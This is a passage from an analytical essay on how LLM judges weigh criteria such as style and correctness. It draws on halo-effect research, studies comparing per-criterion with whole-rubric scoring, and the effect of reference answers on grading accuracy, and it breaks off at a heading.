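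Even a judge that weighted the criteria equally wouldn't produce equal correlations. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 12,000 single judgements by GPT-4o. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie a set of correlated scores. Correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one dimension, which the researchers named quality. The published results imply a correlation of about .81 between correctness and style, and about −.29 between conciseness and style.

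From these figures we can work out what would happen if a judge standardised the five scores and simply added them up.

| Criterion | Reported correlation with overall score | Expected correlation under equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Style | .999 | .82 |
| Completeness | .963 | .84 |
| Correctness | .881 | .90 |
| Safety | .727 | .46 |
| Conciseness | .114 | .12 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the reported figures use each chatbot's score over many judgements, and such aggregates usually correlate more strongly than single judgements. Still, equal weights would give conciseness almost exactly the low correlation that the researchers found, .114, so that figure is no evidence that the judges ignored conciseness. Long answers tend to win on completeness and style and lose on conciseness, so the conciseness score mostly cancels out. The correlation for correctness is also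 about what equal weights would give. Safety scores were nearly identical for most chatbots, which is reasonable if few of the questions were dangerous.

The remaining criterion, style, has a correlation much too high for equal weights. But the style scores don't seem to measure style as the prompt defined it. The prompt asked judges to mark down long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. The top-ranked chatbot's answer to one question opens with "What a fantastic idea!", gives 24 list items under bold headings, and ends by summing up and wishing the user luck. Yet this chatbot must also have come first for style, because the style ranking matched the overall ranking perfectly for every judge. Unless the other answers were even more formulaic, the judges' overall impressions of the answers probably raised their style scores. Such a halo effect would produce the same correlation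 as judging on style alone.

The order of the criteria might also explain the result. Style came last on the list, so the judge probably wrote its verdict on style just before its overall verdict. If the judge tended to repeat its previous answer, whichever criterion came last would seem to determine the overall verdict. Shuffling the criteria would be an easy way to test this.

The definition of correctness also makes the .881 hard to interpret. A factually accurate answer loses marks for typos or for ignoring a requested format, both of which a judge can see from the question and answer alone. This probably makes correctness look more closely related to style than factual accuracy is. The prompt also told judges that short answers usually score higher on correctness, which has the opposite effect if judges otherwise prefer long answers.

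### One wrong fact and a sarcastic rewrite

Feuer and colleagues also altered the answers of the top-ranked chatbot in four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Version | How it differed from the original | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | GPT-4o-mini rewrote it with as few different words as possible | 8% |
| Wrong | The researchers changed one salient fact | 13% |
| Concise | GPT-4o-mini shortened it as much as possible | 63% |
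| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini made the tone rude and jeering | 96% |

If the chatbot's win rate had started at 50 percent, it would have fallen to 43.5 percent after the factual changes and to 2 percent after the sarcastic rewrite. The researchers conclude that judges are harsh on unusual style and lenient on major factual errors.

But the wrong version changes much less of the original answer than the sarcastic version does. In the published example, a user asks for help building a chatbot that answers questions from PDF files and spreadsheets. The wrong version changes one of the 24 list items, which now recommends formatting the data inconsistently "to facilitate easy querying". The sarcastic version changes almost every line and loses some of the practical advice along with the polite tone. The step about choosing a language-processing library becomes a joke about how many there are. A fair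 comparison would pair one wrong fact with one rude sentence, or an answer that is wrong throughout with one that is rude throughout.

The bland version, by contrast, changes too little. In the published example, "a fantastic idea" becomes "a great idea" and much of the rest stays nearly the same. The judge may have had little to object to, so the 8 percent loss is weak evidence of how much varied wording matters.

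The result for the concise version is the most informative. GPT-4o-mini shortened the answers under instructions to remove helpful tips and code comments, which made them less complete, so some loss was fair. However, the judge's prompt rewarded conciseness and warned against favouring long answers. A loss of 63 percent suggests that the warning had little effect.

The judge didn't reward every sign of effort. In another test, the researchers inserted references into a weaker chatbot's answers, hoping to make the answers look more authoritative. The score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

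Even if the changes had been the same size, the loss from a wrong fact wouldn't be enough to determine how much weight the judge gives correctness. A judge that noticed one error in eight and rejected those answers outright would take away about 13 percent of the score, and so would a judge that noticed every error and made a small deduction each time. The first judge would need help finding errors, and only the second gives correctness too little weight. The judge's correctness scores for the altered answers could distinguish the two explanations, but Feuer and colleagues report only the loss in the overall score.

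### Checks against questions with known answers

Feuer and colleagues also compared the judge's rankings with tests that don't need a judge. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at .81 with scores from Chatbot Arena's human voters. They correlated at only .51 with LiveBench and .40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated with each other at .94. With eight models, though, a correlation of .51 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about −.3 to .9.

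A training experiment gives clearer evidence. The researchers further trained a version of Llama-3-8B on pairs of answers in which one was labelled as better. Its score from the Arena-Hard-Auto judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average on tests of knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. For two other versions, the judge's score rose by 8.1 and 4.6 points, while the knowledge average fell by 1.0 and 1.8.

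This result shows that the judge can favor a chatbot's answers much more even when the chatbot's knowledge hasn't improved. This finding doesn't depend on how the judge scored the criteria or on the order of a list. The judge may still have been right to prefer the new answers, because the knowledge tests used different questions and the chatbot may have become better at explaining the knowledge it had.

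The researchers also replaced the technical questions with ones from general forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking hardly changed. They think this means the scores depend only modestly on subject matter. We would also expect this result if better models are better at most subjects, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

Any attempt to estimate a judge's weights assumes that its overall verdict is some combination of its scores on the criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested that assumption on the same benchmark with the same five criteria. For each judgement i, they predicted the overall verdict o from the five criterion scores f:

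o_i = β_0 + β_1 f_i1 + β_2 f_i2 + … + β_5 f_i5 + e_i

The β's are the weights that best fit the judge's verdicts, and e is the part of the verdict that the scores don't predict. The share of the variance in verdicts that the formula explains is its R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their mean)

They also fitted a more flexible formula that includes squares and products of the scores. *Schematic adherence* is the larger of the two R-squared values. If it is 1, the criterion scores fully determine the verdict, and if it is 0, the formulas can't predict the verdict from the scores at all.

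| Judge | Explained by the simple formula | Unexplained by either formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 87.4–90.5% |

When DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning, it gave five scores and then a verdict that was almost unrelated to them, so it makes little sense to ask which criteria it favoured.

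Some of the unexplained variance may come from the judge weighting the criteria differently from task to task. The study's prompt included an instruction to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task, for example whether factuality mattered more than style. Suppose a judge goes entirely by correctness on half the tasks and by style on the other half. If the two scores are unrelated and equally spread, a single formula for all tasks will explain only half of the variance, even though the judge followed its own scores every time. If the scores correlate at .81, as they roughly did for GPT-4o, the formula will explain about 90 percent. Changing weights could therefore account for a large unexplained share only if the judge often relied on a criterion whose scores diverged from the others, such as conciseness.

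Technical failures added to the problem, because the researchers' software recorded a tie whenever it couldn't read a score in the judge's reply. This happened in less than 0.1 percent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, but in 8 to 17 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B in the study's first three settings. Failures at that rate would weaken the link between scores and verdicts, but they can't account for 90 percent of the variance.

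A high value isn't proof of good judging either. A judge could achieve perfect schematic adherence by forming a general impression and copying it into all five scores. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this, because the rank correlation between criteria was above .93 for most pairs. (Asking about one criterion at a time changed the scores considerably but largely preserved the ranking of chatbots.)

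Correlations this high also make the fitted weights unreliable. If two criteria correlate at .93, the standard error of each one's weight is about 2.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A small change in the data could move much of the apparent weight from style to correctness, or the reverse.

### How ratings hide the unexplained part

Arena-Hard-Auto combines all the verdicts on a chatbot into one number, much like an Elo rating, and ranks chatbots by that number. It counts strong preferences three times as heavily as weak ones. When Feuer and colleagues applied their formula to these ratings, the five criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variance, whereas they had left a quarter of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's individual verdicts unexplained.

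Averaging can raise the share of variance that the criteria explain, even when the judge is very erratic. Suppose the criteria explain 10 percent of the variance in single verdicts, all of it from differences between chatbots, and the other 90 percent is random. Averaging 1,000 verdicts per chatbot reduces the random part to 0.09 percent of the original variance, so the criteria would then explain about 99 percent of the variance in the averages.

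The small number of chatbots also raises R-squared. With twelve ratings, five columns of random numbers would explain about 45 percent of the variance on average. The flexible formula has 21 coefficients, so it can fit any twelve ratings perfectly. Its reported R-squared of 1.000 is uninformative if the regression used one rating per chatbot.

Feuer and colleagues say the conversion creates an illusion of stability. This criticism seems partly unfair, since the purpose of asking 500 questions is to average out random variation. If a judge's unexplained preferences are random, its ranking of chatbots can still be sound. However, averaging won't remove a consistent preference for something outside the rubric, and the near-perfect fit doesn't rule one out.

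The .999 correlation for style in the earlier study calls for the same caution, because it was also calculated from chatbots' scores over many verdicts. With the simple formula, all five criteria together explained 70.3 percent of the variance in single verdicts by GPT-4o-mini. Style alone can't have explained more, so its correlation with single verdicts was at most .84. The prompts differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain the difference between .84 and .999. Chatbots that scored well on style also scored well overall, but that doesn't show that style decided each comparison.

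Together, the two studies make implicit reweighting look less certain than the title *Style Outweighs Substance* suggests. The judges clearly penalized brief and sarcastic answers, and they penalized a single error only slightly. It is still unclear whether they gave correctness a low weight, because the criterion scores seem to reflect a single overall impression of each answer, and for some judges the scores barely predicted the verdict.

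### Eighty-seven attributes, each judged separately

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), a much larger study, avoids several of these problems. It had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers collected from 17 public datasets. Each model gave an overall verdict and, in separate requests, said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, verbosity or warmth. Because the requests were separate, the models couldn't copy an earlier score into the verdict.

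Each model compared the answers on every attribute twice, once in each order, which took 182.7 million requests. Cao and colleagues used a comparison only if the model picked the same answer both times. They then fitted a formula for each model that predicts its overall verdicts from its own attribute comparisons. The formulas predicted about 82 percent of verdicts correctly.

The table gives results for six attributes. The weights ignore direction, and an average attribute has a weight of 1.

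| Attribute | Agreement between judges, all pairs | Agreement when they chose different winners | Average size of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.8 |
| Detail level | 93.9% | 92.5% | 0.6 |
| Formatting | 85.3% | 84.5% | 0.4 |
| Hallucination rate | 89.0% | 89.2% | 2.3 |
| Final-answer correctness | 88.1% | 66.0% | 3.9 |
| Factual accuracy | 83.0% | 64.2% | 1.2 |

Final-answer correctness had the second-largest weight of all 87 attributes, after harmfulness. The eleven attributes in the correctness group made up 13 percent of the list but had about 20 percent of the total weight. Correctness therefore appears to affect these judges' decisions, but they often disagree about which answer is correct, while nearly always agreeing about which is longer.

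The drop to 66 percent makes the disagreement about correctness look larger than it is. If correctness strongly influences the verdict, two judges who chose different winners are more likely to have disagreed about correctness. Across all pairs, agreement on final-answer correctness was 88.1 percent, not far below the figure for verbosity.

But agreement counts only the comparisons that both judges judged consistently. When two judges chose different winners, both judged verbosity consistently 44 percent of the time, but final-answer correctness only 10 percent of the time. Sometimes the two answers were probably equally correct, or the question had no final answer. In other cases the judge may have been unable to tell which answer was correct. Either way, correctness often can't affect the verdict despite its large weight.

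The same filter produced the extra agreement behind the paper's main finding, which Cao and colleagues call "hidden consensus". It discarded inconsistent readings of attributes, but the overall verdicts had no such filter. After also excluding two small models that usually favoured the second answer, they found that judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent of attribute comparisons. They argue that judges mostly assess the attributes alike but weigh them differently. When they used a single reading of each attribute without the filter, judges agreed on attributes 76.5 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed on overall verdicts (76.7 percent).

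Judges do seem to differ in their weights, since each judge's weights were similar when Cao and colleagues fitted them to different halves of the data. When they replaced a judge's weights with another model's, the formula's accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points when they replaced its attribute comparisons. They warn that the two replacements aren't equally large changes, so this is only a hint that the comparisons matter more than the weights.

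Judges agreed well about which answer contained more invented material but much less about which was more accurate, although both judgments require knowing the facts. The answer judged more accurate was the one labeled as preferred in the datasets 73.7 percent of the time, while the answer judged to have less hallucination was the preferred one only about 55 percent of the time. Judges may have treated an answer with more specific claims as having more hallucination, which they could do without checking the claims.

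### Setting the weights outside the judge

If a judge's weights are wrong for some purpose, one can ask it only for the attribute comparisons and combine them with a formula. Cao and colleagues tried this for each dataset, leaving the judges and their comparisons unchanged. They fitted new weights on three quarters of the labelled pairs and tested the formula on the remaining quarter. Agreement with the labels rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.5 percent to 72.0 percent.

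A further test with four judges compared this reweighting with the more common approach of listing criteria in the prompt. Both methods used the six attributes with the largest weights for each judge and dataset. One method listed them in the prompt as a rubric and let the judge reach its own verdict. The other used fitted weights to combine the judge's existing comparisons on those attributes.

| Judge | Original verdicts | Six criteria in the prompt | Same six, reweighted | All 87, reweighted |
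|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 72.0% |

Reweighting did better than the rubric for three judges and about equally well for Qwen3.5-27B, but the comparison somewhat favours reweighting. The formula took each attribute's weight from the labels, while the rubric only named the attributes. The formula also used comparisons that the judge had made consistently in both orders, which required at least twelve requests for six attributes. A fairer comparison would have stated the weights in the rubric and averaged the judge's verdicts over both orders.

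Listing criteria also didn't reliably move the judges' weights in the intended direction. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric raised agreement with the labels but moved the judge's estimated weights further from those that best fitted the labels. For all four judges, the original attribute comparisons predicted the new verdicts less well than the old ones. The rubric may have changed how the judges compared the answers on each attribute, not just how they weighted the attributes, but Cao and colleagues didn't measure this directly.

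Fitted weights can only be as good as the labels they are fitted to. Choosing the more verbose answer matched the label 79 percent of the time in Nectar, a dataset labeled by an AI model, but only 27 percent of the time in PPE Best-of-K, which includes comparisons based on correctness. Weights fitted to Nectar would probably reward length, so someone who wanted accurate answers would make the problem worse by using them.

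A formula can also appear to detect errors when it has learned a shortcut. The largest gain was on RM-Bench, where average agreement rose from 65 to 94 percent. In the pairs the researchers used, the correct answer was always plain and the incorrect one always elaborate, so a formula could succeed just by choosing the plainer answer. Without RM-Bench, the average gain across datasets falls from 5.5 to 4.0 percentage points.

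The result was the opposite on JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness. Average agreement fell from 73.2 to 70.9 percent, and some judges that had done very well on their own lost more than ten points. Kimi-K3 fell from 93.5 to 80.5 percent and Gemma-4-31B from 88.3 to 77.3 percent. JudgeBench had only 463 pairs for fitting 87 weights and 154 for testing, so part of the loss may be due to fitting noise. But when a judge can solve a problem, its own verdict may already be correct, and a formula that mixes in dozens of other attributes can reverse it.

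## How far a score on one criterion spills over to the others

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after studying officers' ratings of their men. He thought that officers saw a man as generally good or generally inferior and rated each quality to match. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports the results for 137 aviation cadets. Ratings of intelligence correlated at .64 with ratings of character, .58 with leadership and .51 with physique. The correlation with physique is the most suspicious, since it's hard to see why more intelligent cadets should also be better built.

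But intelligent people may also tend to be better leaders, so some of the .58 correlation could be accurate. Psychologists call the correlation that exists in the people or texts themselves true halo, and the part that raters add illusory halo. Some of the correlation between the chatbot judges' scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, where most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above .93, could also be true halo.

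In *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, Eckes and Jin (2022) describe three sources of illusory halo. A rater may form a general impression, focus on one striking feature such as handwriting, or fail to understand how the criteria differ. Clearer definitions of the criteria should help with the third source but probably not with the first two.

*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) concluded that separating true from illusory halo was impossible in most practical settings, and called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research. The correlations in a set of ratings may not even reveal much about the people rated. In an experiment in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in true halo. Their ratings reflected the differences only slightly, and did so reliably only when the differences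 were extreme.

### The correlation left after removing ability and severity

One common approach is to estimate how good each essay is overall, subtract what that predicts from the scores, and see whether the remainders still correlate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with a Rasch model, which predicts scores by adding and subtracting a few quantities:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

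P_k is the probability that an essay gets score k on a criterion, and P_(k−1) is the probability that it gets the next score down. The essay's overall quality, usually called ability, is θ. The judge's severity is α, the criterion's difficulty is δ, and the difficulty of reaching score k is τ_k. The remaining term, ρ, allows for differences between repeated rounds of scoring.

The fitted model gives an expected score for each combination of judge, essay and criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the model's predicted standard deviation. Suppose the model expects a judge to give two essays 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument. If the judge gives one essay 160 for both and the other 80 for both, the residuals for grammar and argument rise and fall together, which they don't if each essay gets 160 for one criterion and 80 for the other.

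*Residual halo* is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria. With five criteria, there are ten correlations to average. The model subtracts severity, so a harsh judge's low marks on every criterion don't count as halo.

Some true halo can remain after the subtraction, because the model estimates only one ability for each essay. An essay with excellent grammar and vocabulary but weak arguments will have positive residuals for both grammar and vocabulary, and these match because the essay is strong on both.

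The measure can also miss illusory halo that all the judges share. If fluent prose impresses every judge equally, the model estimates that fluent essays have higher ability, and nothing remains in the residuals. So residual halo mostly captures impressions particular to one judge. For a rubric meant to reward accuracy, the shared halo may be the more serious problem.

Eckes and Jin tried a different model, which sorts raters into two classes. Normal raters treat some criteria as harder to score well on than others, while halo raters treat all of them as equally hard. When they applied the model to two sets of ratings from a German-language examination, it classed three of the 12 raters in one set as halo raters, but it didn't fit the data better than the ordinary model. It also works only when the criteria differ in difficulty, because otherwise the two kinds of rater would look the same.

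### An audit of twelve LLM judges

Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The twelve judges included versions of Anthropic's Claude, Amazon's Nova and Meta's Llama, but none of the strongest current models. Each judge scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination three times. The judges marked five competencies in a single reply, which was too short to include any reasoning before the marks.

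The raw correlations between competencies averaged from .48 to .79, depending on the judge. Residual halo was much lower, averaging .264 and ranging from .15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to .49 for Nova 2 Lite.

The human comparison came from American school essays, each scored by two trained raters. The raters' residual halo was between .00 and .07 on one set of essays and .26 on another, and Sunkavalli's pooled figure was .148. The judges' residual halo exceeded the human figure by .116, narrowly meeting the pre-registered criterion of more than .10.

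That margin is too small to support much of a conclusion. Four judges with values of .38 or more raise the mean, and the median of the twelve, .22, would have missed the threshold. Only five judges met it individually. The human baseline also averages two very different results, and the judges as a group were indistinguishable from the raters with the higher result.

A further problem is that the humans and the judges had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the judges score the American essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to all the scores for each set. (Amazon's platform had withdrawn access to the twelfth judge.)

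| Scores | Whose scores went into the model | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, first American set | The two humans | .00 to .07 |
| Human raters, second American set | The two humans | .26 |
| Human raters, first American set | Two humans and eleven judges | .36 and .47 |
| Human raters, second American set | Two humans and eleven judges | .53 and .59 |
| LLM judges, first American set | Two humans and eleven judges | .07 to .36, median .19 |
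| LLM judges, second American set | Two humans and eleven judges | .27 to .58, median .37 |

When Sunkavalli put the judges into the same statistical model as the human raters, the human raters' residual halo rose from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59, even though their marks hadn't changed. This reversed the comparison, and no judge now had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. Sunkavalli warns that halo figures, including the audit's own pre-registered ones, can't be compared across studies with different calibrations or different essays.

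Part of the increase probably comes from how the model estimates ability. With only two raters, each rater's general impression makes up half of the evidence about an essay. If the raters' impressions are independent and equally variable, measuring each rater against the group average removes half the variance of that rater's impression when there are two raters, but only a thirteenth when there are thirteen.

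The joint model may also put the humans at a disadvantage. Eleven of its thirteen raters are language models, so the estimated ability is mostly their consensus. A human who disagrees with that consensus about an essay as a whole will have residuals that all have the same sign, even if the human is right. The Brazilian data fit this explanation, because the human scores there, alongside those of twelve judges, had a residual halo of .48.

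So the reversal doesn't show that the judges have a weaker halo effect than people. Sunkavalli treats the later check as the better estimate but considers the question unresolved. The check came only after an outside review had questioned the first comparison, and if that comparison had gone the other way, it might not have been rechecked.

Halo may not be a stable property of a rater. In *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, Murphy and Anhalt (1992) measured it repeatedly in a laboratory. It was moderately stable when the same raters watched the same people do the same things, but when the people's behaviour changed, the stability coefficient was only about .20. A developer who measures a judge's halo on school essays therefore shouldn't assume that it will be the same on medical answers.

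### What planted flaws do to unrelated scores

A correlation also doesn't show which score influenced the other. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) added flaws to texts to see which scores changed. They started with 1,000 good texts, such as summaries of news stories and dialogues, and had GPT-4 add 18 kinds of flaw, each meant to damage only certain qualities. Human annotators who checked a sample mostly agreed on which criteria each flaw should affect when those criteria were defined in detail.

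The table gives the average number of points that GPT-3.5 took off for four of the flaws, on a five-point scale.

| Flaw | Grammar | Coherence | No contradiction of the source | No invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Statements that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Invented details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

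Spelling mistakes lowered the score for agreeing with the source by 1.22 points, although a misspelt summary can be faithful. Contradicting the source had a larger spillover. It lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points, about three quarters as much as it lowered the score for agreement, which the flaw was meant to affect.

Halo seems to increase the influence of whatever the judge detects, so it doesn't always favour criteria that can be judged from the text alone. GPT-3.5 had the source to compare with each text, detected the contradictions and lowered the text's scores on nearly every criterion. In a weighted total, that would give accuracy more influence than its nominal weight. Without the source, GPT-3.5 couldn't have detected many of these contradictions, and spelling would have been the flaw most likely to lower other scores.

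It can't help with flaws that a judge misses. Changing the order of the sentences lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points, although the human annotators agreed that the change should matter.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that a flaw should affect, but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. GPT-4 judged only a fifth of the texts, and it had written the flawed versions, which might have made it better at spotting them. Both models are now obsolete, and newer ones may separate the criteria better.

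To reduce this spillover, Hu and colleagues told the judge to rely only on the stated criterion, which brought slight, unstable improvements. Having it list problems before scoring, check its own evaluation, or read the definitions of the other criteria generally didn't help much. When they left the criterion blank, bad grammar and contradictions still lowered the scores, which suggests that the models apply a default standard of quality regardless of the criterion.

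### Scoring one criterion at a time

The usual remedy is to send the model a separate request for each criterion, so that the judge can't copy a score from one line of its reply to the next. But Hu and colleagues' judges scored one criterion per prompt and still showed spillover, so separate requests don't prevent all of it.

Essay raters show a similar pattern. In *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers had four groups of raters score one quality each, while a fifth group scored several. They found evidence of illusory halo when one rater gave several scores, and they could distinguish at most two qualities in the scores. Eckes and Jin point out that raters who each score a single quality can still all respond to the same feature of a text.

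Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced halo in Sunkavalli's audit. In an exploratory test added after the main study, six cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays, one competency per call. Their median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and halo fell for five of the six. Some of the fall could be due to chance, because a judge's scores vary a little from call to call. An unusually generous reading in a single call can raise all five marks at once, whereas separate calls let the marks vary independently.

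Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran three LLM judges on the same 5,003 judgements, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The material included chemistry answers, chatbot replies and essays by learners of English, all with human labels.

| Judge | Accuracy gained by judging the whole rubric at once | The same, without the learner essays | Verdicts that differed between the two methods | Verdicts that differed when the whole-rubric calls were repeated |
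|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Judging the whole rubric at once was slightly more accurate overall, but the gains for the first two judges came from the learner essays. Without those essays, none of the differences was statistically significant. Rao and Callison-Burch also compared the methods for each judge on each of nine sets of material. The difference was reliably smaller than five points in 16 of the 27 comparisons, inconclusive in 7 and significant in 4, with two of those 4 favouring each method.

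The method changed individual verdicts more often than repeating the same calls did, but the changes were about as likely to make a verdict wrong as right. Even the gain on the learner essays may have little to do with halo. Luna had been marking them much too harshly and became less harsh with the whole rubric. Its accuracy on syntax rose from 13 to 31 percent, while its accuracy on cohesion fell from 45 to 33 percent.

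This comparison has a weakness as a test of halo, because it counts agreement with human labels as accuracy. If the people who marked the learner essays let their judgment of one quality influence their scores on another, a judge with a similar halo would match their labels better. Agreement could then improve while the scores on each criterion became less informative.

Separate calls also cost more. Judging the whole rubric at once took about a fifth as many requests but cut the cost by only 45 percent for Luna, 44 percent for Gemini and 19 percent for DeepSeek.

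### Long records of an agent's work

The case for judging each criterion in a separate call is stronger when the judge has a lot to search through. Peng, Qi and colleagues found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) that judges made many more mistakes about coding agents when checking several criteria at once. A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, and the judges had to check a full record of its actions. These records averaged 49,400 tokens (word fragments), compared with 7,100 for the research reports in the same benchmark.

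Six judges assessed yes-or-no criteria one at a time and in batches. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that a text meets and on criteria that it fails, so guessing gives 50 percent.

On research reports, judges' scores changed by less than two points when they graded four criteria at a time, although several judges lost about five points with three at a time. On coding agents, every judge did worse with four or five criteria in a call. Kimi K2.6 lost 31 points with four, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five. Both had scored between 80 and 85 on the full benchmark with single criteria, so losing that many points would leave them close to guessing.

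The exact figures are noisy. The batching test used a fifth of the benchmark, which should include only about 29 coding criteria that an agent had failed. These were spread over four categories, so one more missed failure could move a judge's overall score by nearly two points. One judge gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call after losing 9.5 with two. Still, chance is unlikely to explain losses of 15 points or more across the panel.

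Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to having to make several decisions from the same long record, where the evidence is spread across edits, failed attempts and repairs. This differs from halo because a judge may overlook a broken rule on page 60 without having any general impression of the agent. A separate call helps because the judge can search the record for one thing.

### What another call cannot add

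In the coding test, the evidence was always somewhere in the record because Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that depended on missing outside information, such as a requirement to use the most up-to-date sources when no date was given. Their results therefore show how well judges find available evidence, but don't show what judges do without it.

If a model doesn't know why beta cells fail, it still won't know when a separate call asks it to score only the correctness of the diabetes reply. It no longer sees its score for style, but it still reads the same smooth prose, which may make the false explanation seem more likely to be true. Separate calls should work better for a mistake like the credit that raters gave the globalization essay for citations it didn't have, because anyone who looked for citations could see that there were none.

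Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority answer can't correct a mistake that the judge usually makes. If a judge has a 40 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no criterion correctly, and its answers in different calls are independent, the majority of three calls will be right 35 percent of the time, and the majority of nine 27 percent. Peng and colleagues found that voting improved most judges a little, mainly in the first three to five votes, by averaging out random mistakes.

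Different judges often make the same mistakes too. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors that Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written judgements, made with the most confidence. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time when they scored one criterion per call, and 96.8 percent when they scored the whole rubric at once. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Splitting the rubric into separate calls therefore did little to prevent these shared errors. Missing evidence may not explain all of them, since the human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria didn't state.

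Removing the halo effect can reduce the influence of a criterion that the judge can't check. If scoring each criterion in a separate call stops a judge from basing its correctness marks for the diabetes replies on style, it may give nearly every reply the same mark, so correctness hardly affects the total. The marks would no longer reward good prose, but they still wouldn't distinguish true replies from false ones.

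## What happens when the judge is given the evidence

If a judge doesn't know why beta cells fail, a textbook would help it more than another call would. If style gains influence because the judge can't check the facts, then giving it the right evidence should make its correctness scores more accurate and reduce the influence of style. Whether this works depends on how directly the evidence answers the question on the rubric.

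### Reference answers to finance questions

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 finance questions with full reference answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. In one example, a customer leases telephones for two years and pays $3,000 of the cost in 2023. The reference answer spreads the total cost evenly over the lease, which gives the correct expense for that year, $7,875. An answer that wrongly gives $3,000 can be just as well written.

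The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older set of test questions for chatbots. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people who could see the reference answer marked each of the 1,200 answers. If any part of an answer was wrong, the whole answer counted as wrong. The researchers left out the 14 percent of answers for which the marks were inconclusive.

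Five of the models then judged each answer correct or incorrect. Every judge had also answered the questions itself, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions it had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human marks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got right, expert reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, expert reference |
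|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, agreement averaged 0.42 on questions the judges could answer and 0.12 on questions they couldn't. The second group of questions is presumably harder, but difficulty alone can't explain the gap. With an expert's reference, agreement on those same questions rose to 0.65, slightly above the 0.59 for the questions the judges could answer. (Kappa depends on how many of the answers are correct, so comparisons between the two groups are rough. Comparisons within a group don't have this problem.)

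The reference also made up for a weaker judge. Given a reference, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human marks more closely than GPT-4o did without one.

All these models are now old, and GPT-4o answered only 68 percent of the finance questions correctly. Current models would probably get more of them right, so fewer of these questions would cause trouble. The weakness would remain on the questions current models get wrong, and a developer can't easily tell which those are.

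#### Wrong references

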